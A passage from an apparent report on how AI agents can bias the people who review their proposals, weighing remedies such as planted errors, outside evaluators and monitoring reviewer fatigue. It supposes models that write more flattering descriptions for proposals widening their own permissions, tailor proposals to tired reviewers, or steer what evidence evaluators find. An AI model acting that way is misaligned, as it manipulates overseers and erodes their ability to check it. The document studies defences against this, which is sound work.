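Even with narrow redaction rights, a developer can withhold a lot of evidence. In November 2026, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR could still contradict the company in public, and it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

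That assessment didn't examine influence on reviewers, but evaluators with similar access could investigate questions that the shop can't. They might check whether a vendor trains on its customers' approvals, or whether a new model writes more favourable descriptions for proposals that would widen its permissions. They would have to visit the shop to measure its engineer's catch rate.

Evaluators are reviewers too, and if they use a company's own AI agents to search its records, those agents affect which evidence they find. Evaluators could test the agents by planting a few known problems in the records and checking whether the agents find them.

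### Proposed remedies and how well they work

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents make the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. According to Cornelißen, they also want decision points to be visible during the work. They advise organisations to identify which decisions need a person's own judgment and to set aside time for it, since a signature is now weaker evidence of independent judgment. Cornelißen adds that teams could record which alternatives the agent suggested and which ones a person examined. Turner proposes standing instructions for the agent to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

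The coin-flip trial didn't test any of these remedies. The closest test is an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which 48 people with some statistical training read results from a data-analysis agent. One question, for example, was whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and defensible analyses of the data gave answers ranging from negative to positive. Each participant saw a single analysis for one question, always the one with the highest or lowest result, and three or nine analyses with different results for another.

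Participants marked the answer they thought most likely before and after seeing the results. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards an extreme result:

(final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has moved 60% of the way to that result, so they score 0.6. Showing people several analyses lowered this score by about 0.28 on average, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range. Seeing several analyses didn't clearly make people less certain, and showing nine had little advantage over showing three. Participants rarely thought of specific alternatives by themselves.

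Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written article, estimates that reviewing a display of these decisions takes about 138 extra seconds. It also describes Sidecar, a Google DeepMind prototype that points out choices the user's request left open. Sixteen people who tried it reported that they considered more alternatives but also used more mental effort. Five mentioned its novelty, so the benefit might fade.

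In the shop, the engineer could see the failure rate for library updates calculated in three reasonable ways, with results such as 0.5%, 1.1% and 2%. She would know that the case for an exemption depends on the definition of harm. But in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, experts chose the analyses. If the shop's system chose the three calculations, it would have agenda control over those too.

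There is less evidence that explanations and training help. Bihorac describes a 2023 study in which biased AI predictions lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of an X-ray the model had used did little to help. All 44 doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Incentives may help more. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, people followed the wrong advice less and declined to answer more often, though they still declined far less often than people without AI.

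Mitchell and colleagues would also monitor how people review. They suggest watching for several warning signs:

- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less as the day goes on.
- She asks for no more information when the stakes rise.
- The agent's descriptions become more confident, easier to skim or longer as she tires.

The last sign could reveal that a vendor's system has learned to write its proposals for tired reviewers. These signs are easy to collect but ambiguous, since an engineer may also review faster because she knows the software better. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could misuse it, and that people may change how they work to score well. They offer no experiment of their own, but they make a sensible case for combining remedies. Breaks, planted errors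 and later audits don't rely on the reviewer's judgment at the moment of approval, so they can still work when that judgment declines.

Checking everything would be impractical. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Checking samples would take far less time. If the shop planted 50 patches a month, had the engineer record her view on 100 others at five minutes each, and repeated ten analyses at an hour each, the checks would take about 27 hours, not counting the time needed to write the planted patches. That is roughly a sixth of the time the shop already spends on review.

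No single method covers all five routes:

| Method | Choice of proposals | Argument | Evidence | Reviewers' habits | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise what the system favours | Only if someone adds outside options | Yes | Only if the evidence changes with the coin flip | Partly, if repeated over time | No |
| Plant bad proposals | No | Partly, if the descriptions vary | Partly, if some plants omit a key test | Yes | Yes, by estimating missed failures |
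| Record a view first | No | Yes | No | Partly, by showing when reviewers have no view | No |
| Repeat the analysis without the system | Partly, if the analyst chooses the problem | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, by recalculating the failure rate |
| Fix tests and reporting rules in advance | No | No | Yes | No | Partly, by fixing what counts as failure |
| Follow up rejected and unmade proposals | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes, by supplying missing outcomes |
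| Have a second system argue the other side | Partly, if it can propose alternatives | Yes | Partly, by pointing out omissions | No | Partly, by challenging the record |
| Read reasoning or study internals | Intent only | Intent only | Intent only | No | No |
| Admit outside evaluators | Partly, by testing the model | Partly, by testing the model | Partly, by testing the model | Only if they study the reviewers | Partly, by checking the vendor's records |
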